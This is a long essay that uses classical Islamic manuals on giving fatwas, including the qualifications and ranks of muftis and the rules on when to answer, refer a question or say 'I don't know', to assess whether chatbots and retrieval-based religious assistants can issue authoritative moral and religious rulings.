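# Should AI systems issue authoritative moral and religious rulings, and under what conditions?

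## What makes an answer a ruling, and what authority does it carry?

A moral or religious ruling is an answer that tells a person what they may, must or must not do in their own case, given so that they can act on it. Rabbis, priests and Muslim jurists have given such answers for centuries, and parents and friends have done so less formally. People now also ask AI systems whether they may miss a fast, lie to a dying relative or keep an inheritance that a brother thinks is his. The reply can settle the matter for them even if nobody intended it as a ruling.

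Jurists in Islamic law wrote detailed manuals, known as adab al-mufti ("the manners of the mufti"), on who may answer moral and religious questions, how to answer them and when to keep silent. The manuals take Islam's sources and purposes for granted, and a secular reader will not accept everything in them. But they deal with a situation that chatbots have made common again, in which a stranger asks a private question, the answerer knows only what the stranger chose to mention, and the stranger acts on the answer.

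### Fatwas, muftis and the manuals

A fatwa is a non-binding opinion on a point of Islamic law that a qualified jurist (mufti) gives in reply to a question from an asker (mustafti). Many readers know the word only from Ayatollah Khomeini's call in 1989 for the murder of the novelist Salman Rushdie, but most fatwas are about everyday matters such as prayer, medical treatment, marriage or money. Khomeini's text did not use the word fatwa, as Skovgaard-Petersen (2015) points out in *A Typology of Fatwas*. It used hukm, which can mean either a judge's verdict or the ruling inside a fatwa. The public tends to call all of these fatwas.

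Most muftis work within a legal school (madhhab), a tradition of Islamic law with its own methods and settled positions. The four main Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and they disagree on many details. A jurist who derives his own ruling from the sources practises ijtihad. Someone who accepts a jurist's position without knowing its proof practises taqlid. The thirteenth-century Damascus scholar al-Nawawi, in *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, defines taqlid as following a person who could be wrong. Nearly everyone who seeks a fatwa practises taqlid, and so, to varying degrees, do most muftis, whom the manuals sort into ranks.

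Al-Nawawi wrote this chapter for the introduction to his large commentary on Shafi'i law, and he names the three earlier books he condensed. Al-Saymari wrote the oldest around 1000. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi, the historian of Baghdad, wrote the second later in the eleventh century, and Ibn al-Salah, a specialist in hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) who died in 1245, wrote the third. All of them were Shafi'is. Other schools also had writers on the subject, though Saylan's *Muhammed Ed-Destinâî’nin Âdâbü’l-Müftîn Adlı Risâlesi* describes a four-leaf treatise from about 1500 as the first independent Hanafi work on the method of giving fatwas.

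Such books were written partly because, for a long time, most muftis held no official appointment. Al-Khatib wanted the ruler to vet them, on the advice of trustworthy scholars, and to ban the unfit under threat of punishment. Usually, though, a jurist's teachers and peers vouched for him, and the manuals listed what they should look for. The manuals also covered how a mufti should behave when answering a question. For example, he should leave no blank space on the paper, in case the asker adds words that change the answer.

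### A mufti's opinion and a judge's verdict

A mufti and a judge in an Islamic court both state what the law is, but only the judge can compel anyone to follow it. *The Judicial System in Islamic Jurisprudence* (1994) draws this contrast by quoting the Maliki jurist Ibn Rushd, who defined judging as reporting a legal ruling in a binding way.

In a passage that al-Nawawi preserves, the hadith scholar Ibn al-Salah compared a mufti to the narrator of a hadith rather than to a witness in court. A witness speaks for or against particular people, so it matters whether he is a cousin or an enemy of one of them. A narrator passes on something that applies to everybody, including himself, so his family ties do not matter. The mufti likewise informs people on behalf of the revealed law, and his fatwa is not binding, whereas a judge's verdict is. But a mufti who shows hostility to a particular person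 in the fatwa itself becomes that person's opponent, and his fatwa does not count against them.

The classic treatment is a treatise by al-Qarafi, a Maliki jurist of Cairo who died in 1285. According to *al-Qarāfī, Kitāb al-Iḥkām* (Hayashi, 2021), a Japanese translation of the treatise's opening part, he wrote it because the Shafi'i chief judge in Cairo was blocking subordinate judges' verdicts that went against Shafi'i doctrine. Al-Qarafi's own school was among those affected. He used forty questions to examine what a verdict is and why a judge of another school should not overturn it.

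Al-Qarafi answers that a judge creates an obligation or a permission. Where qualified jurists disagree on serious grounds, either view is acceptable until a judge decides the case, and then everyone must respect the decision. The judge may, for instance, oblige someone to pay maintenance, or declare that abandoned land has lost its owner and anyone may claim it. Al-Qarafi limits this power to disputes over worldly interests, which excludes verdicts on worship. He also holds that a verdict has no force if it contradicts the consensus of the jurists or rests on a very weak argument.

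Al-Qarafi asks how a human being can create a rule when the law is God's. He replies that any believer can do so by vowing to perform a recommended act, which makes that act obligatory for him. He argues that if God allows this even to ignorant people when there is little need for it, God surely allows it to learned judges, who need it to settle disputes.

In *The Criterion for Distinguishing Legal Opinions from Judicial Rulings*, al-Qarafi separates a mufti's opinions, which only advise, from a judge's verdicts, which are final. He compares the mufti to a chief judge's interpreter, because the mufti must convey God's law as the interpreter conveys the chief judge's words to people who know no Arabic, without adding or omitting anything. He compares the judge to the chief judge's deputy, who keeps within his commission but decides cases that his superior has never heard. A mufti looks to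 proofs in the Quran and the Prophet's example, while a judge looks to testimony and admissions and must watch for litigants' tricks. A head of state can do both jobs and also raise armies, appoint governors and manage public money. Al-Qarafi puts these acts of government in a separate class because they bind people but remain open to revision.

*Judicial Judgement in Islamic Judiciary* (Mohd Yusob and Ali, 2024) lists the resulting practical differences between a judge and a mufti. A judge must establish the facts, while a mufti may ask about them to understand the question but has no duty to find out whether the asker's story is true. A mufti can also address prayer and fasting, which lie outside a court's reach, and can call an act recommended or disliked, which no court could turn into an order. A verdict concerns only the parties, but a fatwa serves anyone in the same situation, and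 the fourteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Qayyim thought the mufti's position more dangerous in that respect. An AI system that answers millions of people is in the mufti's position because it works from an unchecked story and will give others much the same answer.

### Three meanings of "authoritative"

People who call an answer authoritative may mean that it is likely to be right because whoever gave it knows the subject. They may mean that the person was entitled to answer, either by holding an office or by being recognized by people able to judge. Or they may mean that the answer is binding, so that anyone who ignores it breaks a duty or faces a penalty. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the Islamic material is useful partly because its jurists had to distinguish them.

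In al-Nawawi's view, a person can know the right answer without being entitled to issue it as a ruling. He considers a layperson who has learned the ruling on one matter together with the evidence for it. Jurists held three opinions on whether such a person may give a fatwa on that matter, and al-Nawawi agrees with the strictest, that he may not. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, reportedly gave no fatwas until seventy people had testified that he was fit to. A qualified mufti can still be wrong, and al-Nawawi's rules for such cases require a mufti who discovers his mistake to tell the asker.

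An ordinary fatwa from a respected mufti, then, is likely to be right and comes from someone entitled to give it, but it is not binding. This is true even when the mufti holds an office. Jordan's Iftaa' Department, in its own history, describes an institution dating from 1921 whose mufti answered the public's questions on worship, money and family law. The institution also assigned a mufti to each judge in the cities, but these muftis assisted the judges and did not replace them.

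No court enforces a fatwa, but a believer has a duty to learn what God requires and to do it, and a fatwa may be the best guide available. Jurists therefore argued about when an asker has to follow one. In al-Nawawi's account, al-Sam'ani held that merely hearing the answer creates no duty, and he preferred the view that the duty begins when the asker feels that the answer is sound. Ibn al-Salah held that an asker with only one mufti within reach must follow his fatwa, but that an asker who has others to turn to may consult them, unless the first is clearly more learned and trustworthy.

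A fatwa cannot compel anyone by itself, but a government can make it legally binding. Mohd Yusob and Ali explain that in Malaysia's Federal Territories, a fatwa becomes binding once it appears in the official gazette, and a person who defies it risks a fine of up to 3,000 ringgit, two years in prison or both. Yakar and Dindaroğlu show that royal decrees in Saudi Arabia have turned fatwas into law, including fatwas on abduction and drugs.

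A general-purpose chatbot holds no office and its answers bind nobody, though they may well be right. The danger is that a user who finds them fluent and well informed will assume the chatbot is also entitled to issue rulings, and will treat its answers as binding.

### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a woman asks during Ramadan whether she has to fast the next day, when she will be driving 300 kilometres to visit her sister. Someone who knows Islamic law could give her four different kinds of answer.

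One kind of answer reports a position. Shafi'i jurists hold that a traveller on a long enough journey may skip the fast and make up the day later, provided she sets out before dawn. A historian with no religious commitment could tell her this. In a similar case, al-Nawawi holds that a man who can only transmit from books, and who has only an unreliable copy, should mention what he found "not in the form of a fatwa" and say where he found it.

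Applying the position to her case also requires facts about her journey. Three hundred kilometres is long enough. The concession covers her if she leaves before dawn but, on the Shafi'i view, not if she leaves at nine in the morning. Because the answer is correct only if the facts are, al-Nawawi lets the mufti state in the reply that this is the answer "if the case is such-and-such".

Say she leaves at four. She may now fast or not, and might want advice on which is better. Shafi'i jurists prefer fasting for a traveller whom it does not harm, and Hanbali jurists prefer that she use the concession. A friend who knows that she gets headaches and will be driving alone might recommend that she eat. Muftis gave this sort of practical help too. Al-Saymari thought a mufti who saw a way out of a difficulty should point it out, so long as it wronged nobody. His example is a man who has sworn to spend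 nothing on his wife for a month. The mufti should tell him to give her money from her dowry, or as a loan.

The last kind of answer, a ruling, tells her without conditions that she may skip tomorrow's fast and must make up one day after Ramadan. Whoever gives it has chosen a school's position, accepted her account of the facts and told her what she may do. Al-Nawawi expects a fatwa to be this definite. In his view, a mufti who replies that the jurists disagree, or that there are two opinions, has not answered, because the asker needs something to act on. A mufti who does not know which opinion is stronger should wait or decline to answer.

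The manuals do not set out these four kinds as a scheme, and their use of "report" can cause confusion. When Ibn al-Salah and al-Qarafi treat the mufti as someone who reports, they mean that he adds no obligation to God's law, not that he simply recites what a book contains. A finished fatwa is still a ruling, though a non-binding one.

Secular questions divide in the same way. If a man notices that a colleague has padded her expenses, someone can tell him what the company's code requires, or whether it covers this case. They can also advise him to speak to her privately first, or tell him that he must report her.

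### How a chatbot moves from a report to a ruling

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, learns patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to reply to what a user types. Its answers to private questions resemble fatwas in form because one person describes a situation and that person alone receives a confident reply.

The closest parallel is what Skovgaard-Petersen calls the ephemeral fatwa, which a mufti gives aloud or on a piece of paper and which then disappears. Because it is private, the mufti can fit it to the person in front of him. Skovgaard-Petersen cites the anthropologist Hussein Ali Agrama, who saw a mufti recommend masturbation to a man as a lesser evil than an affair with a married woman. Muftis who publish their fatwas write for a wide audience, so they leave out individual circumstances and state a general position that they can defend.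 Hardly anyone recorded the private answers, so the fatwas available for a language model to learn from are probably mostly general ones, which a chatbot then gives to people in a private consultation.

In that setting, the chatbot doesn't have to say which kind of answer it is giving. Its reply to the woman with the long drive might open with a report that Islam allows travellers not to fast, leaving out the school and its condition about dawn. The next sentence applies the position to her by noting that 300 kilometres counts as travel. The reply then remarks that long drives without water are tiring and that God wants ease for believers, which leans towards a recommendation. It ends by telling her that she does not need to fast tomorrow.

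Every sentence of the answer follows easily from the one before, and she has received a ruling, but the hour of her departure never came up. If she leaves at nine in the morning, Hanafi, Maliki and Shafi'i jurists would reject that ruling, because they hold that a person who is still at home at dawn must keep that day's fast. Hanbali jurists would let her break it once she was on the road. A mufti can also forget to ask when she is leaving, but al-Nawawi has him sign the paper with his name, his town or tribe and his school, so that the asker knows whose opinion she is following and where to go back with a question.

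## Who was qualified to give a ruling, and could an AI system be?

A mufti's signature helps the asker only if the mufti is qualified to answer. Çınar (2020), in *İbnü's-Salâh'ın Fetva Usûlünün Bazı Temel Meselelerine Dair Değerlendirmeleri*, retells a story from the Prophet's lifetime about men who gave a ruling without being qualified. A soldier with a deep head wound needed a full ritual bath and asked his comrades whether he could purify himself without water. They told him he had to wash, and he died as soon as he did. The Prophet said that they had killed him and that, since they did not know the answer, they should have asked.

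### Al-Nawawi's conditions

Al-Nawawi requires a mufti to be legally responsible, meaning a sane adult who answers to God for his actions. He must be a Muslim, reliable and trustworthy, and free of serious sin and of conduct that would lose him people's respect. He needs a sound mind and composed thought. He must also be a "jurist of the self" (faqih al-nafs), someone who has studied the law so deeply that legal judgment has become part of him. Slaves and blind people can qualify, as can mute people who write or gesture clearly. Ibn al-Salah also does not require a mufti to be male.

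Çınar argues that Ibn al-Salah considered a sound mind and a trained legal sense desirable qualities rather than strict conditions. The evidence is slight and consists mainly of Ibn al-Salah listing them in a separate sentence. Al-Nawawi lists all the qualifications under the heading of conditions, and later repeats that a mufti of any rank needs a trained legal sense.

The jurists agreed that a sinner's fatwa is not valid for other people, however learned he is, although he must follow his own reasoning in his own affairs. Because an ordinary asker cannot investigate a mufti's private life, al-Nawawi accepts a mufti who is outwardly upright, even if nobody has examined his private conduct.

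He requires a fully independent mufti to know the Quran and the hadith, which passages cancel earlier ones, Arabic grammar, the rules of analogy, and the points on which scholars agreed and disagreed. The mufti also needs long practice in using this knowledge, and enough arithmetic for the cases that call for it. The mufti must have memorised most rulings and be able to look up the rest easily.

A mufti could not decide for himself that he met these conditions. Malik had his seventy witnesses, and *Irsyad Usul al-Fiqh Series 24*, from the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia, quotes him as saying that he first asked two scholars, Rabi'a and Yahya ibn Sa'id, and would have stopped if they had forbidden him. It also cites Ibn Hamdan, a thirteenth-century jurist, who held that an unqualified person who gives a fatwa without dire need commits a sin, and Ibn al-Jawzi, who held, like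 al-Khatib, that rulers must forbid such people to answer. Ibn al-Salah wanted anyone who vouched for a mufti to be learned enough to tell a real one from a doubtful one, because laypeople are so often deceived.

### The five ranks

Few people could meet the full standard, so Ibn al-Salah sorted muftis into ranks, and al-Nawawi adopted his scheme. Hallaq (2001) describes the scheme in detail in *Authority, Continuity, and Change in Islamic Law*. To see how the ranks differ, suppose someone asks whether using an asthma inhaler breaks the Ramadan fast, and no jurist has yet discussed it.

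The independent mufti works out from the Quran and the hadith what breaks a fast and why, then decides whether using an inhaler does, without following any school. The founders of the schools were jurists of this kind. Ibn al-Salah thought there had been no independent muftis for a long time.

A mufti of the highest rank within a school can do nearly the same work. He follows the founder's way of reasoning because he has examined it and finds it the best, and he does not simply accept the founder's conclusions. Some eminent Shafi'is claimed this rank, but Ibn al-Salah doubted that most of them were as free of taqlid as they said.

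The next kind of jurist derives rulings from the positions of his school's founder, as the founder derived them from scripture. Shafi'i law holds that a substance breaks the fast if it enters the body cavity through an open passage, and he would use that rule to decide whether an inhaler does. In al-Nawawi's view, someone who acts on the jurist's answer is following al-Shafi'i rather than the jurist.

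The jurist of the fourth rank knows the school's positions and their proofs, can defend them, and can judge which of two opinions is stronger. He also reasons from settled cases to new ones. He falls short of the rank above because he has memorised less, has less practice in deriving rulings, or is weaker in legal theory.

The lowest-ranking mufti has memorised most of his school's positions and understands even the obscure ones, but he is weak on the proofs. He answers from what the school's authorities have written. He may go further only when he can see without much thought that a new case is no different from a written one, or that it clearly falls under one of the school's general rules. If a new case, such as the inhaler, needs more thought than that, he should not give a fatwa on it.

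Every rank requires memorising the law, so cleverness alone is not enough. Al-Juwayni, an eleventh-century Shafi'i, barred experts in legal theory from giving rulings if they had not memorised much of a school's law. Such a scholar has to ask a mufti about questions in his own life, like everyone else.

A jurist may also qualify in one field only, such as inheritance or the rites of the pilgrimage. Some scholars rejected this, and Ibn al-Sabbagh allowed it for inheritance alone, but al-Nawawi accepts it in general. Inheritance suits a specialist because so much of it is calculation. One of al-Nawawi's examples is a man who leaves a wife, both parents and two daughters. The wife is due an eighth of the estate, each parent a sixth and the daughters two thirds between them. In twenty-fourths, these shares add up to 3 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 27, which is more than the whole estate. The jurists therefore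 divide the estate into 27 parts and keep the same numbers, so the wife's eighth becomes a ninth (3/27), as the caliph Ali said.

### The man who knows a book or two

A person who has memorised only a book or two of his school's law falls below all the ranks. Al-Nawawi says that a layperson with nobody else in town must first do his best to reach a real mufti elsewhere, and may put his question to this man only if that is impossible. If the man finds the exact case in a book known to be accurate, and he is someone whose reports are accepted, he passes on the ruling as it is written, and the layperson is then following the founder of the school. If he does not find it, he may not reason by analogy from what he has. Ibn al-Salah's reason is that he could be mistaken even when he is convinced that the two cases are alike.

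The man must also make clear whose position it is. Several Shafi'is held that someone who merely follows a school may not give fatwas at all, while al-Qaffal allowed it. Ibn al-Salah took the prohibition to mean that such a person may not present the answer as his own and should attribute it to al-Shafi'i's school. He regarded people who answer this way as stand-ins for muftis, not real ones. Ibn Rushd, as Hallaq recounts, was stricter. He let Malikis who had only memorised their school's positions apply them in their own affairs but disqualified them from answering others. Asked in about 1125 what a mufti needed "in these times of ours", he replied that the requirements do not change with the times.

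A mufti who ruled from a book depended on having an accurate copy, and handwritten copies of even good works could contain errors. Al-Nawawi tells a mufti with an unreliable copy to look for others that agree with it. An expert may sometimes trust a doubtful copy because he would notice if words had dropped out. A mufti who finds no better copy may give a fatwa from the one he has only if the passage fits the school's principles and he could have derived such a ruling himself.

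Even a perfect copy would not be enough. Al-Nawawi forbade Shafi'i muftis who depended on transmission to rely on only one or two books, because the authors disagreed about which opinion the school preferred. He warned that ten books may present a matter as settled and still contradict the majority of the school or al-Shafi'i's own words. But he thought one sufficiently thorough book could solve the problem, and he hoped readers of the commentary he was writing would need no other.

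### Where chatbots and retrieval systems would fall

The ranks are based on the assumption that people learn the law before they learn to extend it, so a jurist who can derive new rulings also knows the old ones. Language models do not follow that order. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions drawn from 38 legal texts. The models did worst on tasks that require exact knowledge of a text, such as listing the conditions a jurist set for a contract. They did better at explaining the reason for a rule or applying it to new facts. Elmahjub and colleagues suspect that general reasoning and long answers make the models look more competent than they are.

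A person with this profile would resemble the theorist whom al-Juwayni barred. A chatbot that answers from its training alone is in one respect worse off than the man with his book or two, because it has no text to consult. It usually gives no source, and it routinely extends what it has learned to new cases. Newer models may recall the texts more accurately, but better recall would not make them cite their sources.

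A retrieval system, which looks up passages before it answers, comes closer. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of this kind that has handled more than 140,000 conversations since 2023. It searches the Quran, hadith collections, Quran commentary and an encyclopedia of Islamic law of about 18,000 pages. Its instructions forbid it to attribute a ruling to a scholar without a retrievable reference, or to declare one legitimate position definitively correct. Its developers therefore want it to report the positions on disputed questions and leave the choice open, which is roughly what Ibn al-Salah asked of someone who only follows a school.

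Ansari departs from Ibn al-Salah's rule when it does not find the exact case. The model may search up to ten times, and then it has to give the best answer it can from what it has found. The man with the book would have to admit that his book does not cover the question. Kadous and colleagues report that they switched to a newer model partly because it was better at combining passages into a coherent answer. Most users would welcome that, but an answer combined from passages on travel, illness and fasting may match no case that any jurist wrote about. Ibn al-Salah forbade the unqualified to construct such answers. If experts found that a system constructed them reliably, his reason for the ban would weaken, and the system would look more like a mufti of the lowest rank.

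The rule about one or two books applies less clearly to Ansari. Its legal material comes from a single work, but that work is an encyclopedia that collects the positions of many jurists, so it is closer to the all-sufficient book al-Nawawi hoped to write than to a short manual. Users still depend on the encyclopedia's editors' choices, and about 35% of Ansari's answers cite no primary source, though some of those will be greetings or help with a sermon rather than rulings.

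The one-field specialist has a closer counterpart in software. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Qatar that sends inheritance questions to a calculator with fixed rules, so that the language model does not do the sums. The calculator checks who is related to the dead person and removes anyone the law excludes. It then assigns the fixed shares, gives the remainder to relatives on the father's side, and scales the shares down when they exceed the estate, as in the case of the wife, parents and daughters. Where the schools disagree, it shows the competing divisions side by side. The system in *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) also checks its output against fixed rules. Language models can also do well at inheritance without a calculator. In *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025), three models voting together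 scored up to 92.7%.

A calculator like this could meet al-Nawawi's knowledge requirement for an inheritance specialist, but it would still depend on an accurate list of heirs. Al-Nawawi says an answer about brothers must specify whether they share both parents with the deceased or only one, and a grieving user may not think to mention this.

### Does a machine fail on character?

Akmal, Rasyad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Fatwa* that even a future AI system that knew the law as well as any mufti could not give fatwas. They cite a hadith that puts the sin of a fatwa given without knowledge on the person who gave it, and argue that software cannot bear a sin because it is not legally responsible. They also regard giving a fatwa as an act of worship, which requires an intention that a machine does not have. They call the limit "normative-ontological" because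 it concerns what kind of thing a machine is, not how well it performs. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) similarly requires that every morally significant act be traceable to a responsible agent who answers to God.

Yet Akmal and colleagues also compare AI to the reference books that scholars consult, and a book has no piety or intention either. Someone who reads al-Shafi'i's position in a book follows al-Shafi'i, not the book. Al-Nawawi makes the same point about a layperson who consults a man with a book or two. If an AI system displays the relevant passage and names its source, its lack of piety seems to matter no more than a book's.

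This is a good reply for a chatbot that only displays passages. It does not cover one that chooses between passages, rewords them and applies them to the user's life, because no book does that. Passing on a position also has moral requirements, since even a narrator of hadith, Ibn al-Salah's model for the mufti, has to be honest.

How much further the reply can go depends on why jurists wanted upright muftis. One plausible reason is that an asker who cannot check an answer has to trust the mufti who gives it. The rule about the learned sinner fits this reason. He may rely on his own reasoning, so the jurists did not think sin had ruined it, but other people cannot be sure that he reports it honestly. If that were the whole reason, askers might be able to trust a machine on other grounds, such as repeated testing and open sources. Kadous and colleagues, for instance, publish the instructions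 that govern Ansari.

But it is probably not the whole reason. Al-Nawawi's conditions exclude even a gifted child who knows the law and tells the truth, and an honest non-Muslim who has studied Islamic law for forty years. The requirements to be an adult and a Muslim concern who has the standing to speak for God's law. Accountability can also make a person careful. Malik said that before answering, a mufti should picture himself facing Paradise and the Fire and ask how he will end up. A chatbot faces no consequences for a wrong answer. Readers who do not share the theology can set aside the requirement to be Muslim and still want advice from somebody who has to answer for it.

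The people who build an AI system cannot meet the conditions on its behalf. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) suggests a parallel between the sincerity and effort that Islamic reasoning values in a jurist and those of the engineer who builds a religious AI system. Akmal and colleagues also look to the humans, since they hold that the sin of a machine's wrong fatwa would fall on those who designed, managed and promoted it. But the engineer has not heard the question and usually could not answer it. The soldier's comrades were presumably sincere too, but they lacked knowledge. Even if the engineer is pious and the machine is learned, no one has both qualities and has judged the case.

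A mufti who reads the question, checks the machine's draft and signs the answer meets the conditions, but the fatwa is then the mufti's, with the machine as an assistant. Ahmed (2024) recommends this kind of partnership in *Fatwā and AI*, arguing that chatbots lack empathy and a feel for context.

### What more capability could change

Better systems could meet the conditions of knowledge, since nothing in principle stops a machine from mastering the texts, the grammar, the disagreements and the arithmetic. A machine can already look things up faster than any jurist. Al-Nawawi also tells muftis not to answer when they are angry, hungry, sleepy or in pain, and a machine has an advantage here because it is none of these. The trained legal sense is harder to assess because it consists of more than knowing facts, but scholars could judge a system's by reading its answers to difficult cases, much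 as a teacher judges a student's.

Making an AI system more capable would not make it a Muslim or legally responsible before God. It also would not make the system upright, if uprightness means obeying God when one could have sinned. However, a system could become consistently honest in what it tells people, which would serve part of the purpose of requiring uprightness.

Recognition by more learned people depends partly on the system's capability and partly on the people judging it. Scholars could examine a system and vouch for its learning. Ansari scored 80% on an introduction to the Quran and 78% on theology in exams at Dar ul Qasim, an Islamic institute in Chicago, though the exams were for students, not muftis. Its satisfaction rate of about 84% among users is the kind of recommendation that Ibn al-Salah distrusted. Any testimony would also go out of date quickly, because the model underlying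 a system can be replaced. Malik's seventy witnesses vouched for a man who remained the same person, whereas Ansari has run on GPT models, then on Anthropic's Claude and now on Google's Gemini, and scholars would have had to examine it again after each change.

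## When should the answer be a verdict, a question back, a referral or "I don't know"?

Even a fully qualified mufti has to decide whether to answer each question he receives. The manuals contain two kinds of advice that are hard to combine. They include praise for scholars who kept silent, but also the view that a mufti who leaves an asker with nothing to act on has not answered.

### The tradition of saying "I don't know"

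Al-Nawawi opens his chapter with sayings in favour of silence. Ibn Abi Layla, who had met 120 of the Prophet's Companions from Medina, recalled that when someone asked one of them a question, that man passed it to another, who passed it on again, until it came back to the first. The Companions Ibn Mas'ud and Ibn Abbas said that anyone who answers every question is mad. Al-Haytham ibn Jamil saw Malik reply "I don't know" to 32 of 48 questions. When someone told Malik that a question was easy, he grew angry and said that nothing in knowledge is light.

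Al-Nawawi says he includes these sayings for their blessings, so they are partly devotional, and nobody took 32 out of 48 as a target. But they have a serious basis, since a mufti's wrong answer misreports God as well as harming the asker. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, said that the askers got the pleasure and he got the burden, so he would give no fatwas if he did not fear that knowledge would be lost.

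Pride also tempts scholars to answer when they don't know. The website IlmGate quotes al-Mawardi, an eleventh-century Shafi'i jurist, who reasoned that because nobody can know everything, there is no shame in not knowing something, and so none in admitting it. A chatbot has no pride, but the company that sells it may worry that users will leave if it says "I don't know" too often.

Silence can be a mistake too. When someone asked al-Shafi'i why he had not replied to a question, he said he was waiting until he knew whether it was better to keep silent or to answer.

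### Why a list of opinions is not an answer

Al-Nawawi holds that "there is a difference of opinion" is not an answer, and neither are replies such as "there are two narrations" or "that is up to the judge". He cites a group of leading scholars as precedent for holding back when the mufti cannot tell which opinion is stronger. They declined to rule on people who break an oath because they forgot it.

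According to *İbnü’s-Salâh’ın Müftü ve Müsteftînin Uyacağı Âdâb/Kurallar Hakkındaki Görüşleri* (Çinar, 2020), Ibn al-Salah also thought that a mufti who offers two opposed opinions leaves the asker helpless and defeats the purpose of a fatwa. Ibn al-Qayyim disagreed and allowed a fully qualified mufti who could not make up his mind to report only the disagreement, because otherwise the asker would be left alone with the question.

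Both sides want to help the asker, and which is right may depend on the question. Suppose a woman asks whether she owes zakat, the yearly alms, on the gold jewellery she wears. Hanafi jurists say yes and most others say no. A mufti who tells her only that still helps her more than one who stays silent, because she can satisfy both views by paying. But if a husband has pronounced three divorces at once, reporting the jurists' disagreement does not tell the couple whether they may go on living together. Most jurists hold that the marriage is over, while Ibn al-Qayyim and some others count a single divorce, which the husband can take back.

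Al-Nawawi thinks an asker who receives opposite fatwas from two muftis may follow either, but that a single mufti may not present both opinions and let the asker choose. The likely reason for this apparent inconsistency is that each of the two muftis has weighed the case and committed himself to an answer. A mufti who only lists opinions leaves the weighing to someone who cannot do it.

The rule is written for people who can weigh opinions. On a disputed question, Ansari's instructions allow it to give only the kind of reply that al-Nawawi rejects. Such a reply is honest from a system that nobody has recognized as a mufti, as long as it tells the user that she doesn't have a ruling yet and where she could get one.

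### When a mufti has to answer

*The craft of Issuing Fatwas*, from Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar Al-Ifta, bases the duty to answer on a verse of the Quran against concealing scripture and a hadith that threatens a bridle of fire for anyone who hides knowledge. The duty is collective, meaning that the community needs some people to give fatwas but not everyone. It becomes personal when a town has only one mufti. If a second mufti lives there but is away when the question arrives, jurists disagreed about whether the first must answer. Al-Nawawi thinks he need not, and cites Ibn Abi Layla's account of the Companions, who passed a question round until it came back to the first man asked. Ibn Abi Layla does not say whether that man then answered, but the Companions could pass the question on because others were able to answer it.

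A chatbot is often the only source available when a user has a question at three in the morning. On al-Nawawi's reasoning, being the only one available would not oblige even a qualified mufti to answer, so long as the user could wait and ask someone else. The soldier with the head wound could not wait long, but his comrades harmed him more by answering than they would have by saying they did not know.

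A mufti also has no duty to answer about something that has not happened. When someone asked the Companion Ammar ibn Yasir about a matter, he asked whether it had happened yet. It had not, so he said there was no need to bother with it until it did. Ibn al-Jawzi, in *تعظيم الفتيا* ("Exalting the Fatwa"), says the early scholars generally did this. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta lets a mufti decline a hypothetical question if the answer would need ijtihad.

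Taken literally, the rule would exclude the woman who wants to know about tomorrow's fast, and no mufti would turn her away for that. It makes better sense as a rule about questions on which no decision depends. Chatbots receive many of these from students and curious people, and a report of what jurists have said is usually enough for them. But some users are embarrassed and present a real problem as hypothetical, so a chatbot would do well to ask whether anyone has to act on the answer.

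### Asking for the missing fact

A mufti may know the law and still not know enough about the case. Al-Lumai (2026), in *Key criteria of answering questions among Usul al-Fiqh scholars, and their impact*, repeats a story from Ibn al-Qayyim about the early scholar Ayyub al-Sakhtiyani, who used to make people ask their question twice. The second telling made the problem clearer, and the asker might add a detail that changed the ruling. Al-Lumai argues that managers at Al Rajhi Bank in Saudi Arabia would not have had to go back to their religious advisers if the muftis had taken more care to understand each question and answer it exactly. He illustrates this with three of the bank's fatwas, which are too few to show how often misunderstanding causes repeat questions.

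Al-Nawawi calls an unqualified answer a mistake when the ruling depends on details the asker has not given. The safest course is to question the asker, write the fuller question on the paper and answer that. If the mufti knows which version of the case is real, he may answer that version alone and state the condition. He may also give a ruling on every version, and al-Nawawi tells him to do this when the asker cannot be found.

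The Maliki jurist Abu al-Hasan disliked such lists because he thought they taught immoral people what to say. A man who reads that an oath sworn under threat does not bind him may go home and claim he was threatened. Çinar reports that Ibn al-Salah rejected this objection. A list does let an honest asker find his own case.

Al-Nawawi records the objection without settling it, but he guards against a similar danger in lawsuits. If one party asks what would make a certain claim succeed, the mufti should not say, in case somebody loses a right as a result. He may ask the party what he is claiming, then point out what supports the claim and what does not. The asker therefore has to describe his situation before he learns which description would help him. A chatbot could work in the same order, but a dishonest user can open a new conversation and tell a different story more easily than an asker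 in Damascus could walk to another mufti.

A mufti sometimes knows more about a case than the written question states. Al-Nawawi says he should answer the question as written or make the extra fact a condition of his answer. Ibn Hamdan, whom Al-Lumai cites, flatly forbids a mufti to rule based on his own knowledge of the case. That knowledge may be wrong or irrelevant to the question. Chatbots that store facts from earlier conversations run the same risk. A chatbot with a record that the user is diabetic may tell him he need not fast when he is asking for his brother. If it stated its assumption, he could correct it.

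Conditions matter most when a wrong answer could get someone killed. If someone reports that a man has said "Prayer is a game", the mufti must not reply that the man deserves death. He should say that if the words are proved, the ruler must first ask the man to repent. If the words could have an innocent meaning, someone must ask the speaker what he meant. Some muftis still prized brevity. When a long question ended "Is it permissible or not?", Abu Hamid al-Marwarrudhi once answered, "No, and with Allah is every success." According to Çinar, Ibn al-Salah thought a bare yes or no was too short because the asker might misunderstand it.

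### Questions to postpone, refer or leave alone

Al-Nawawi lets a mufti who receives several questions on one sheet answer the ones he is sure of and write that the rest need more thought. If he cannot understand a question and the asker is not there, he can write that he needs a fuller account, or ask the asker to come and explain. If he understands the question but does not know the answer, al-Khatib tells him to direct the asker to another mufti or, if there is none, to wait until he knows the answer.

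Some questions belong to other specialists. Al-Saymari and al-Khatib send people who ask about obscure words in the Quran to experts in Quran commentary, unless a legal ruling depends on the word. Al-Nawawi sees nothing wrong with a jurist writing down the meaning if he knows it.

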